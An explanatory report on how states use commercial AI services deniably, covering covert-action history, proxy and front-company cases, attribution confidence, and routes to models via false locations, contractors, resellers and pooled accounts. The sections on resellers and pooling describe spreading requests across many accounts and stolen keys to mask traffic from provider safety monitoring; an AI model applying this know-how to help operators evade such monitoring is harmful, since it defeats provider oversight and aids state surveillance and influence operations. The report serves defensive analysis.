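# Commercial AI services as deniable channels for state-sponsored operations

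## What does it mean for a state to act deniably?

A state acts deniably when it arranges an operation so that it can credibly deny involvement if the operation is exposed. Governments have long done this through contractors, hired hackers and front companies, which are firms whose ordinary business hides who owns, funds or directs them. Commercial AI models, which companies rent out over the internet, now do much of the hacking, propaganda writing and surveillance that such people did. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic removed an account whose user ran about 300 fake social media accounts, copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council that avoided mentioning the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links that account, with "high confidence", to UAE government officials.

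### Plausible deniability

The classic statement of the idea is in NSC 10/2, a directive that the US National Security Council issued on 18 June 1948. It put the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in charge of "covert" operations. The directive, as quoted in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, defined these as operations that the government conducted or sponsored, for or against foreign states or groups, and planned so that US responsibility was "not evident to unauthorized persons" and so that, if they were uncovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility".

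The condition that the government be able to disclaim responsibility assumes that secrecy will sometimes fail. A planner under NSC 10/2 therefore has to prepare for exposure as well as try to prevent it, and must settle in advance whose name is on the lease and whose money pays for the operation. The directive covered propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and support for underground resistance movements, among other things, but excluded espionage and open fighting by recognised military forces.

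An earlier directive, NSC 4-A of December 1947, had given the CIA responsibility for psychological warfare. According to the State Department's historians, one reason was that the agency controlled unvouchered funds, which it could spend without the usual receipts and so with little risk of exposure in Washington. The agency's covert work grew quickly after that, and by the end of Truman's presidency he was the only person outside the CIA with authority to order or stop an operation.

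The Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, written during the US Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, kept the same core idea that the sponsor conceals the activity so that it can plausibly deny responsibility. More generally, plausible deniability is a sponsor's ability to disown an operation because the evidence tying the sponsor to it is missing or contestable. The sponsor need not remove every trace, as long as the remaining evidence is open to dispute.

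Deniability also depends on who has to find the denial plausible. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), a glossary for US intelligence analysts, lists the target, the sponsoring country's public and third parties as possible audiences. A denial that nobody in the target's government believes may still satisfy the sponsor's voters, or a neutral country that would rather not take sides.

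### Hiding the act and hiding the sponsor

Intelligence officials distinguish between "covert" and "clandestine" operations, though everyday English treats the words as synonyms. A clandestine operation hides the act itself, while a covert operation hides its sponsor. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), written for the US Congress, explains that clandestine work is often fairly passive collection of intelligence, whereas covert action has a visible public effect and aims to change conditions abroad. Copying a foreign ministry's email is clandestine, and it succeeds only as long as the ministry does not notice. Flooding a country with posts from invented citizens is covert. People have to see the posts for the campaign to work, so the state can hide only that it paid for them.

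An operation can be both clandestine and deniable, and it can also move from one to the other. If a ministry finds an intruder in its mail server, the theft is no longer clandestine, and the sponsor can only hope that nobody can prove who sent the intruder. The National Intelligence Council calls an operation "detectible" when outsiders can establish that it happened, even if they cannot establish who was behind it.

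Congress has tried to turn these shades into a scale. A 2022 law, whose text appears in the U.S. Code's *Development of definitions for certain terms relating to intelligence* (2022), grades hostile operations by what the adversary intends and what the United States finds out:

- A covert adversary operation is meant to escape detection, and does.
- A detectible covert operation is meant to escape detection and fails, but the evidence stays below the level at which the United States would publicly name the adversary.
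- An unattributable operation is one the adversary wants the United States to notice, while staying below that same level.
- A deniable operation is one the adversary expects the United States to notice and attribute, and denies anyway in order to limit the response.
- An open operation is one the adversary acknowledges.

In the 2022 law, Congress uses "covert" for what DeVine would call clandestine. Two years later, the National Intelligence Council's lexicon returned to the sponsor-based meaning and gave "deniable operation" as another name for a covert one. The law's deniable grade is still worth keeping in mind because it describes a denial that nobody in Washington believes. Such a denial is useful anyway, because an official denial makes it easier for the government facing it to choose not to retaliate.

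### From sponsor to target

Most deniable operations have the same structure. A **sponsor** wants something done, an **intermediary** takes on the job, and an **operator** uses a **tool** against a **target**. Suppose a government wants to damage a politician in a neighbouring country. It pays an advertising agency, the agency gives the work to an employee, the employee has an AI model write several hundred indignant posts, and the neighbour's voters read them. An investigator usually starts with the posts and works back towards the sponsor, who can try to break the trail at each step.

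The oldest way for a state to act deniably is to hide its link to an intermediary. It can pay through a front company, or it can give no money or orders and simply decline to arrest useful criminals. Anthropic describes hired influence firms as a source of deniability for whoever commissions them. In one case, it traced about 70 fabricated news sites to a French advertising agency but could not establish who the agency's customers were, and it found no evidence that any government directed the work.

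An intermediary can divide the work among people who never learn who the client is or who the other workers are. Operators can separate themselves from their tools by renting servers under false names, logging in through a virtual private network (VPN, which masks a user's network address) or using a stolen password. They can also strip signs of origin from material before it reaches the target. For example, Anthropic caught users instructing its model to remove the names of state media outlets from articles before republishing them as independent local reporting.

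A sponsor would want more than one of these breaks, because a leaked contract or a talkative employee can expose the sponsor even if nobody has examined the posts.

The people and firms in the middle of the chain are often called proxies. A proxy is a person or group outside the state's own organs that acts for the state's benefit with its direction, support or toleration. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) starts from the scholar Tim Maurer's broader definition, "actor B acting for actor A", and arranges Russia's cyber proxies along a spectrum. At one end are hackers whom the intelligence services commission directly. In the middle are criminal gangs and politically motivated hackers who enjoy varying degrees of official tolerance. At the other end are commercial enablers, firms that willingly sell infrastructure to malicious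 users. A group's place on the spectrum can change from one operation to the next.

Hakmeh and her co-authors expressly exclude automated systems from their definition. This makes sense because an AI model is a tool, neither loyal to a government nor hired by one. The company that runs the model is harder to classify. Like the commercial enablers, it supplies something the operator needs, but a company that bans such operators when it finds them is not a willing participant.

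### How a commercial AI service works

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. The model stays on computers that the provider controls. A customer opens an account, sends the model a written request (a prompt) and receives text or computer code in return. Customers who want their own software to send requests use an application programming interface (API) and attach an API key, a long secret string, to each request. The key identifies the account to charge but not the person using it, so a thief with a stolen key looks at first like the customer.

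The provider accumulates a record of each account's sign-up details, payments, network addresses, prompts and outputs. The prompts are unusual evidence for an investigator because they can show what a user is doing with the service. A company that rents out servers knows who pays for a machine but may know little about its use, whereas a user who asks a model to write fifty angry posts about an electricity tariff has told the provider the purpose of the posts.

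Several arrangements reduce this record or move it elsewhere. An access reseller is an intermediary, often unauthorised, that buys or steals access to a model and resells it. The provider's records then identify the reseller instead of the customer using the model. Under zero data retention, which some providers offer to business customers, the provider does not keep prompts and outputs, but it still knows who the customer is, or at least who the customer claimed to be. An open-weight model can be used without a provider. Its developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can download them and run the model without the developer seeing how it is used.

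The most recent change is that AI tools can do more of an operation unaided. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by running commands and using software tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns an answer and waits. Anthropic found operations in which agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and copied data for hours or days with little human input, although people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. As work shifts from operators to tools, a sponsor needs fewer people who could reveal its involvement. But if the agent runs on a commercial service, instructions that a manager might once have given a colleague in person now pass through the provider's computers.

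### Three kinds of attribution

Attribution can be technical, political or legal. Technical attribution uses evidence to identify who carried out an operation. Political attribution is a government's decision to say who was responsible. Legal attribution is a finding that the operation counts in law as the state's own act.

Technical attribution can identify the machine behind an attack without identifying the person at the keys, or identify that person without establishing who is ultimately responsible. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes these three levels, which correspond roughly to the tool, the operator and the sponsor. Investigators draw on computer forensics, human sources, intercepted communications and knowledge of politics, but Lin thinks some uncertainty always remains, for the attacker as well as the victim. A state cannot be sure that its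 disguise will hold, and deterrence depends on that risk.

Governments can know who was responsible and keep quiet, or name a culprit and publish very little evidence. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some of the official statements it examined mentioned evidence, and only a few included a level of confidence. Legal attribution is harder still. Hakmeh and her co-authors argue that the law requires such a high degree of state control over a proxy that Russia often escapes responsibility for what its proxies do. Anthropic's finding about the UAE is a technical attribution by a private company. It doesn't commit any government to a position, and no court has to accept it.

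### How sure is "high confidence"?

Analysts seldom have proof, so they grade their judgements, usually as low, moderate or high confidence. Security companies borrowed this scale from US intelligence. The security company Sophos reserves high confidence for judgements based on consistent, good-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps or assumptions and little potential for deception. It warns that these judgements can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence generally means that the evidence is too fragmentary or doubtful to support a firm conclusion.

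Confidence describes how well the evidence supports an estimate of probability, and it is easily confused with the probability itself. A research note from the US National Intelligence University gives an example with two invented countries. An analyst can reasonably write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and hold that view with moderate confidence. Calling the invasion almost certain while professing low confidence makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. US analytic standards therefore keep statements of confidence and probability out of the same sentence, according to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*. The article also notes a continuing debate over whether vocabulary meant for forecasts suits attribution, which concerns something that has already happened.

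The confidence grades are also not fully standardised. According to the National Intelligence University, US agencies mostly agreed on the three levels but not on the criteria for them. All of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception, and many products seemed to default to "moderate". The badly flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction used confidence language without explaining it. One organisation's "high" may therefore not match another's, and no grade corresponds to proof in court, where different rules of evidence apply.

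A confidence grade also applies to a single judgement, which may concern only one link in the chain. Besides the UAE case, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking user who tracked Uyghurs in Syria and tried to recruit informants there. It calls the operation aligned with the Chinese government, but has only low confidence in the narrower claim that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer. The doubt concerns the link between sponsor and intermediary, which a sponsor would want to keep uncertain.

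### A middleman that keeps records

The older intermediaries had their own reasons to stay silent. A hired hacker who exposes the client also exposes a crime, and the CIA's unvouchered funds were useful because they left few records. An AI provider also puts a private company, often a foreign one, between the state and the act, and the government's name need not appear on the account. But the provider has no stake in the secret and routinely keeps records. It may also see an operation earlier than anyone else. Anthropic notes that a social media site usually encounters a campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas a model provider can see its user plan it. It adds that the provider's view ends when the campaign goes live.

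In the UAE case, the user gave the model a file of standing instructions that named the senior officials who were to receive the work. If the operator had run an open-weight model on a private machine, Anthropic would have had no such file to find. A commercial service can therefore provide evidence linking a state to an operation or help hide the link, depending on how the operator reached the model, what records the provider kept and whether anyone checked them.

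## How well did proxies and front companies hide states before AI?

The intermediaries that states used before AI had good reasons to stay silent, but journalists, prosecutors and former employees exposed many of them. How long a cover lasted varied widely, from a day or less in one case to half a century in another.

### Crypto AG

The longest-lasting of these covers was Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970 to run the company together. The Crypto Museum, which advised the journalists who uncovered the operation, dates the joint ownership from 12 June 1970, with each agency holding half the shares. The CIA became sole owner on 30 June 1994.

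The owners rigged the machines so they could easily break the codes of the governments that bought them. According to the Washington Post's investigation, which the Daily Herald reprinted, the firm sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The customers knew which company they were dealing with and had its products in their embassies, but they didn't know who owned it.

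In February 2020, almost fifty years after the agreement, the Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published the story, working from a classified CIA history of the operation. By the Post's account, the CIA had sold off the company's assets and ended the operation two years earlier. But the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people in the field had long known about the rigged equipment and that only the documents were new.

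Swiss intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with breakable encryption, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English account, explains that the Swiss service kept the scheme secret, collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the traffic too, and never told the responsible minister. A cover can therefore survive discovery if the discoverer gains more from using the secret than from revealing it.

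### Contractors and front firms

North Korea's Chosun Expo was a working business as well as a front. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), a review of Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries*, describes the company based on a US criminal complaint. The two Koreas founded it as a joint venture to run a shopping and lottery website. After the South dropped out, the North kept the firm running and sold software, freelance programming and gambling products. The company employed Park Jin Hyok, whom US prosecutors accused of hacking for the North Korean government. A manager supervised the staff and a political attaché watched them, while ordinary clients kept buying harmless programming work.

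In 2016 hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank, and transfers worth $81 million went through. The FBI tied the hackers to Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company, largely through other companies' records. It obtained about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and found overlaps between accounts that the hackers used and accounts that Park, a Chosun Expo employee, used for the firm's business. The charges, which the Justice Department announced in September 2018, also covered the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Washington had blamed North Korea for that attack in less than a month, but took almost four years to name an employee of the front company.

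China has used both empty fronts and real contractors. In July 2021 US prosecutors charged three officers of the state security department in Hainan province with creating a company called Hainan Xiandun to hide the government's part in a hacking campaign. They alleged that staff at a local university helped manage the firm's payroll and lent it a postal address. The anonymous research group Intrusion Truth had already pointed to the company in January 2020, partly because it and several similar firms had placed nearly identical job advertisements.

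The Shanghai firm i-Soon, by contrast, was a commercial contractor with many government customers. In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 of its internal files on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included contracts with police and state security offices, product brochures, and chat logs in which employees complained about their pay. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. They alleged that the firm billed its government clients between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

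An Iranian operation lost its cover fastest. In October 2020 American voters received threatening emails that appeared to come from the far-right Proud Boys. The US Director of National Intelligence blamed Iran the next day. Reuters reported that the operators had also circulated a video meant to show election fraud, and that file names and a network address were visible on screen. Tracing the emails to particular people took longer. In November 2021 prosecutors charged two contractors for the Iranian company Emennet Pasargad. The US Treasury had already sanctioned the company in 2019 under a different name.

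Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people in St Petersburg to write social media posts under invented identities, including American ones before the 2016 presidential election. Russian journalists were writing about its offices by 2013. In 2015 Lyudmila Savchuk, who had taken a job there to expose it, sued the agency over its employment practices. In February 2018 US prosecutors indicted 13 Russians and three companies, alleging that Concord, a company owned by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, had paid for the work through the bank accounts of about 14 affiliates and labelled the payments as software support. Prigozhin denied any connection until February 2023, when he said he had founded and run the agency.

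Mannan describes how the United Arab Emirates used a private company, DarkMatter, which hired former employees of the US National Security Agency and the CIA and targeted foreign government ministries. Reuters published the first detailed account in January 2019, based on interviews with people who had done the hacking. One of them, Lori Stroud, had left after learning the operation was spying on Americans.

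The United States has also run campaigns of this kind. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to turn people in the Philippines against China's Sinovac vaccine, in a campaign that ran from 2020 to 2021 and was later extended to other regions. Facebook's staff recognised the accounts as the military's in 2020 and complained to the Pentagon. An internal review later criticised General Dynamics IT, a contractor on the programme, for doing too little to disguise the accounts' origin. A senior defence official confirmed the campaign to Reuters but gave no details.

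### Three relations between states and hackers

In these cases, the sponsors' control over the people doing the work varied widely. Maurer's book is the standard attempt to classify these relationships. He distinguishes delegation, orchestration and sanctioning, and treats them as regions of a spectrum along which a state can move.

In **delegation** the state hires an agent and keeps it under close control. Maurer's example is US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence organisation. It hires only firms that are American-owned or have special approval, and their staff on this work must be US citizens with top-secret clearance. The staff may not work remotely, and some sit in the same building as the officials they serve. Contractors who leak information or send work abroad face civil penalties or arrest. These controls address what economists call the principal-agent problem.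 An agent has its own interests, may take more risks than the state wanted, and may even turn on the state, which Maurer calls the "Frankenstein problem".

In **orchestration**, the state supports people who already share its goals. Mannan's example is the Iranian hackers who worked on behalf of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and in 2013 gained access to the controls of a small dam about twenty miles from New York City. US prosecutors charged the hackers in 2016. Some of the groups involved had been independent and politically motivated before the state gave them resources, and some of their members trained Iranian intelligence staff.

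**Sanctioning**, which here means tolerating and not punishing, is the loosest relation. In 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue out of the centre of its capital despite Russian warnings. Pro-Russian activists then flooded Estonian websites with traffic, cutting off access to banks, newspapers and government pages. Maurer argues that the Russian government knew about the activists and chose to do nothing. In 2009 a member of the pro-Kremlin youth movement Nashi said publicly that he and some friends had taken part. The admission did little damage to Moscow because the government had given no orders that anyone could expose.

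A state that wants to control its proxies has to screen, instruct, pay and supervise them, and each step produces documents and witnesses. If it only tolerates their attacks, it leaves almost no evidence, but it cannot choose the target or call off the attack. The i-Soon leak was damaging because the firm was a normal supplier with contracts and invoices, and an equivalent leak about the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia is hard to imagine.

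Maurer's categories illustrate relations in a few countries but don't measure how often each relation occurs. In *Cyberspace and International Relations* (Maurer, 2019), the dissertation that includes the book, he explains that the best data on hacking are classified or belong to security companies, and that doubts about attribution limit what statistics can show. He also found that a country's position can shift, and that the Chinese government tightened its control over its proxies during the preceding twenty years. Russia's position is mixed, since it tolerates independent groups but its intelligence agencies also run operations themselves.

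### Do states outsource in order to deny?

Deniability is the usual explanation for why states use hackers from outside government, but there are others. Private hackers often had the skills before states did, and some governments cannot recruit enough specialists of their own. Hiring them is cheaper than military action and risks fewer lives, and it may also discourage them from attacking the government itself. The political scientist William Akoto, writing in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars*, adds that a state may use a proxy to hide how good its own hackers are. Such a state might not mind its rival knowing who was behind an attack, provided the rival learned nothing about its best tools.

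Justin Key Canfil's *Honing Cyber Attribution* (2016) assumes that an attack is worthwhile when it does the most damage at the least risk to the attacker. Investigators tend to treat a sophisticated attack as the work of a government, but Canfil argues that this overlooks states that help or hire outsiders. On this account, outsourcing could still help disguise a state's role, because a less polished attack looks less like a state's work.

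In *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022), Canfil doubts that states outsource hacking for deniability, citing evidence that some have moved it into their own agencies. If deniability were the main attraction, a state should keep using outsiders after acquiring skilled hackers of its own. If it stops, it more likely hired them for skills it lacked. A government also doesn't need a proxy when attacks are hard to trace, because it can use its own staff and deny involvement. When attacks are easy to trace, a proxy helps only if investigators cannot find its link to the sponsor, and the cases above suggest that they often can.

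Some other facts fit Canfil's doubt. Maurer estimates that the number of states developing offensive cyber capabilities grew from about half a dozen to more than thirty in the decade to 2016, as one would expect if governments were filling a gap in skills. Akoto describes Fancy Bear, the group that hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, as a proxy with only circumstantial links to Russian military intelligence. In July 2018, however, US prosecutors charged twelve officers of that service with the hacking and identified their military units. On the prosecutors' account, Fancy Bear was a security company's name for the state's own staff.

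Akoto collected data on more than 100 hacker groups and their sponsors, and found that states rarely use proxies where voters can hold leaders to account at elections. Oversight by legislatures and regulators made much less difference. Mannan expects nearly the opposite, because open conflict hurts elected leaders politically and so gives them more reason to hide behind someone else. If states used proxies mainly to hide operations from their own public, democracies should use them heavily. But Akoto's result may partly reflect what counts as a hacker group. He notes that the United States gets software and staff for hacking from defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, and a list of hacker groups would probably leave such companies out.

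None of this refutes the deniability explanation. Insourcing is a pattern in the average state over time, and a particular government may still want a cut-out for a particular job. The Hainan case is hard to explain otherwise, because prosecutors say state security officers set up the company themselves rather than hiring a talented supplier. Deniability probably explains fronts better than it explains the hiring of established firms such as i-Soon, which sold services that many Chinese police offices could not perform themselves.

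### Implausible deniability

Canfil assumes that deniability loses its value once people see through it. Cormac and Aldrich disagree in *Grey is the new black* (2018). They distinguish whether the sponsor's role is apparent from whether the sponsor acknowledges it, while most definitions of covert action combine the two. An operation is plausibly deniable when the sponsor's role is neither apparent nor acknowledged. In many famous covert operations, the role was apparent but unacknowledged, and Cormac and Aldrich call these operations "implausibly deniable".

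Most of the examples are from the Cold War. American newspapers discussed the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. In the 1980s President Reagan hinted openly at US aid to the Afghan resistance, and senators toured the Afghan-Pakistani border. In 1964 British officials called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove the government's role in it, and "deniable" if there was respectable evidence but ministers could still bear to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's secret war against Egyptian forces in Yemen was deniable in this sense, and President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about it to send its organisers a Christmas card.

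Cormac and Aldrich argue that sponsors gain from being suspected as long as they admit nothing. They can show resolve without forcing a confrontation. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria, and because Moscow did not acknowledge them as its own, both governments could step back. Confusion over who is responsible also delays alliances such as NATO, which already decide slowly. A sponsor may look more powerful than it is, because people begin to suspect its involvement everywhere. A suspected operation can also help a leader at home. President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the Bay of Pigs, a humiliating failure.

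The rise in Kennedy's popularity after the event does not show that anyone planned for exposure. Most of the evidence also comes from paramilitary operations, which are hard to hide because they involve thousands of armed people. Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge that some well-hidden operations may not have surfaced yet. They also warn that the target can misread the message, as happened when poor communications within the Indonesian army blunted the effect of British raids in the 1960s. They add that rumours can go beyond what the sponsor intended, and people may blame it for things it never did.

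Even so, the argument changes how one should judge the cases in this section, because how much an operation loses when its cover fails depends on whether it needs its audience to be deceived about the sponsor. Exposure would have ruined Crypto AG at any time while the CIA was running it, because the operation depended on customers not knowing. Exposure did much less harm to the Internet Research Agency's sponsors, who wanted Americans to distrust one another and lost little if Americans came to distrust their elections as well. The US military's vaccine campaign needed its readers in the Philippines to believe that the accounts belonged to ordinary people, so exposure during the campaign would have defeated it.

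### How cover failed

The known cases are a biased sample of state operations run through proxies and front companies. Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath's *Security through Obfuscation* presents a dataset of 1,265 cyber operations between 2000 and 2019, but it can include only operations that became known. American prosecutors also supply much of the public detail, and they rarely have reason to charge people who hacked for the United States. We can therefore use these cases to study how cover fails, but not to estimate how often it works.

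Leaks and insiders who talked did the most damage, because they can reveal the link between sponsor and intermediary, which is hard to see from outside. A leaked history exposed Crypto AG, and people who had worked inside described DarkMatter and the Internet Research Agency. Leaked company files exposed i-Soon, and they included the contracts. Large operations are especially vulnerable, since they need managers, budgets and enough staff that someone will eventually be angry about pay or appalled by the work.

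The next weakness was careless operators. The Iranians recorded their own screen, the American contractor's accounts were easy for Facebook to spot, and the Chinese firms reused the text of their job advertisements. Mistakes like these usually lead investigators to a machine, a person or an office, and they then need other evidence to show who was paying. In the North Korean case, that evidence came from records that email and social media companies handed over in response to American search warrants. The hackers had used those companies' services as ordinary customers.

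In these cases, financial records rarely exposed the sponsor on their own, but they helped confirm what investigators already suspected. The payments labelled as software support connected the Internet Research Agency to Prigozhin's company, and the university's help with payroll was part of the case against Hainan Xiandun. A sponsor has to fund its front company somehow, and false descriptions of the payments are then evidence of concealment.

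Court cases named people and published evidence, but usually a year or more after officials or journalists had pointed to the culprit. They also did not always implicate the state. In 2019 the judge hearing the case against Concord found that the indictment alleged only conduct by private actors and did not link them to the Russian government. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the company the following year, partly because a trial could have revealed sensitive information about how they had investigated it.

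Exposure did not always put the intermediary out of business either. Hakmeh and colleagues found that Russian cyber proxies often re-form quickly under new names after police or technology companies disrupt them, because the hosting firms, payment services and suppliers behind them survive. Emennet Pasargad's change of name fits the same pattern, in which a sponsor can lose a company or a few employees and keep the arrangement.

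## How can a state reach a commercial model without appearing as the customer?

States that worked through hired hackers and front companies had to hide from the target, the public and foreign investigators. A state that uses a commercial AI model also has to hide from the provider, which receives every request. A user can invent an account name and disguise the network address, or borrow both from someone else. The text of the requests is harder to disguise, because the model has to process it to produce an answer.

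A state can run an open-weight model on its own machines without dealing with a provider. To use a model that stays on a company's servers, it can lie about its identity or location, have a contractor open the account, buy access from a reseller, or use an API key stolen from another customer. Some state users have also reached an American model unintentionally, because the Chinese AI company whose product they were using forwarded their requests to it.

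### False names and locations

Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China, Russia or Iran, so government users there have to disguise their location just to get access. In the eight months to August 2026, Anthropic removed three accounts whose users worked in or for Iranian state propaganda bodies. They had registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs. But they repeatedly told the model their location, institution and job, and some of the documents they produced carried official branding. Anthropic checked these details against public information about the users.

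Some of this carelessness is hard to avoid. A model cannot draft a ministry's plan without some information about the ministry, and a user who relies on it for office work will eventually reveal details about the office.

Investigators who see through a false location may identify the operator but remain unsure of the sponsor. One group in Russia used Claude to write software for swarms of attack drones, and sent its traffic through rented commercial servers to get around the regional block. Anthropic tied nine accounts to the group. The members had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance programming, and Anthropic concluded that they were freelancers, not a state body. The group claimed funding from the Russian Ministry of Defence and two state-backed technology programmes, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. Freelancers have reason to exaggerate their connections, but a ministry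 that wanted distance from the project would also prefer to pay freelancers.

A user in China posed as a US defence manufacturer while drafting a Chinese-language proposal for a system to intercept torpedoes. The requests exposed the false identity. Anthropic judged that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer hoping to sell to the navy, but couldn't identify the company.

The VPNs that hide users' locations can also help investigators link accounts. Anthropic banned three sets of users connected to Chinese police and state security bodies, and found that two of the sets had used the same VPN exit, the server where a VPN's traffic joins the open internet. Many unrelated customers may share an exit, so this is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger when the accounts also do similar work for similar offices.

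### Contractors who sign up as themselves

A state can hire a firm or consultant that opens the account in its own name. The contractor may not need to lie, because it is the customer and the state does not appear in the account record. A provider that knows who is using the account still has to find out who is paying them.

Anthropic found a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who was using Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The agency didn't need its own account. The finished system runs on local machines with local models, so banning the consultant stopped the design work but not the surveillance. A contractor can use a foreign model to build a system and then hand it over, after which the provider can't see how it is used.

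In another case, Anthropic identified the firm but not its clients. It traced an account that was profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, or someone acting for it. Public sources suggest that S2T is an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The work closely resembled a product in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found among leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf because the briefings were in formal Arabic, in the style of government communications. The style is weak evidence of who ordered them, since a vendor might write a sample that way to impress a ministry.

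Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts producing political briefings for Chinese officials belonged to one actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients and not part of the government. Account records can link accounts through shared addresses and habits, but they identify the client only if the contractor mentions it, which does happen. The user who tracked Uyghurs in Syria also had Claude draft tenders and sales brochures for Chinese government bureaus, which suggested the user was a vendor.

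### Resellers and pooled accounts

An access reseller adds another business between the user and the provider. According to Anthropic, these services, also known as "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, often add stolen keys, and sell access to people the provider doesn't serve. Fortune (2026) describes a network, which Anthropic had reported in February, that ran tens of thousands of accounts at once and spread its requests across different keys and cloud companies.

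Each account the provider sees may therefore carry requests from several strangers. Anthropic investigated one account whose owner had signed up with a randomly generated email address and connected through anonymising servers in the United States. It found that the account relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model in a few days. One of them had drafted an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The application described the laboratory, but the sign-up details could have identified only the reseller, if anyone.

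Hacking groups have also started to build such arrangements for themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two groups that it links to China. UNC6201 tried to use a publicly available program that registers premium AI accounts in bulk and immediately cancels them. Google thinks the group wanted high-end access at scale while protecting its work from account bans. UNC5673, which has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used public software to combine many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that its members could share them and split the cost.

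Pooling also hides patterns. Suppose an operator researches one ministry with sixty requests, spread evenly over twenty accounts, five at each of four companies. Each account then makes only three requests, which could look like idle curiosity, and each company sees only a quarter of the requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that pooling software can mask individual traffic from safety monitoring. It suggests that providers look for the network infrastructure of pooling services, which they can recognise without identifying the users.

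Google's evidence shows that the groups had the software and that UNC6201 tried to use it, but it shows little about what they asked the models to do. Google describes the harm as what the tools allow when people misuse them, and a small company might use the same software to manage its bills. A link to China is also not a finding that the government directed either group.

A group that buys access from a reseller gives a stranger the complete log, which only the group itself would have if it ran a private pool. Anthropic reports that resellers often save conversations without telling their customers, and that the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors to train its own models. Some sellers also defraud their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' requests to a different model and installed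 software that stole their login details.

A reseller may also conceal its owner. Anthropic says that MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious or disclosed link to it. The service sold access to Anthropic and OpenAI models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect users' conversations with American models as training material. The ownership claim comes from Anthropic's own investigation, while Anthropic inferred the motive from which models were on sale. A reseller might offer the same models if its customers could easily buy Chinese ones elsewhere.

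The MiniMax case shows that a user who goes through a reseller to hide from an American provider may be handing everything to a company they have never heard of. Nothing in the case suggests that a government was involved. Crypto AG's customers were in a similar position, however, and that company's owners were intelligence agencies. No published case shows an agency running an AI reseller, but an agency that did so would collect users' questions, much as Crypto AG's owners read customers' encrypted messages.

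### One request through a reseller

An invented example shows how the evidence ends up in different places. An officer in a security service buys prepaid credit from a reseller in the officer's own country. The officer pastes in forty emails that colleagues stole from a neighbouring country's fisheries ministry, and asks the model to list everyone who mentions the coming border talks. The answer arrives within a minute. Four parties now have something in their logs:

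- The reseller has a customer number, a payment through a local app, a network address in the capital, the full text of the request and the answer, and a note of which pooled account handled them.
- The provider has an account that somebody opened nine days ago under an invented name, a payment card, the address of a rented server in the United States, and the same full text. Just before and after it, the account shows a student's essay and some product descriptions for a shoe shop.
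- The person whose card the reseller used has a charge from an AI company on their statement.
- The fisheries ministry has, at best, a record of an unfamiliar login the week before, when the thieves copied the emails. It has no record of the request, which never touched its computers.

The provider can identify the victim, because the emails name the ministry, and could warn it, but it cannot identify the officer. The account details point to an invented person in the United States, and if the provider recognises the reseller's network, that evidence points to the reseller. The officer's next request may go through another account, and the provider may not realise that the two accounts are linked.

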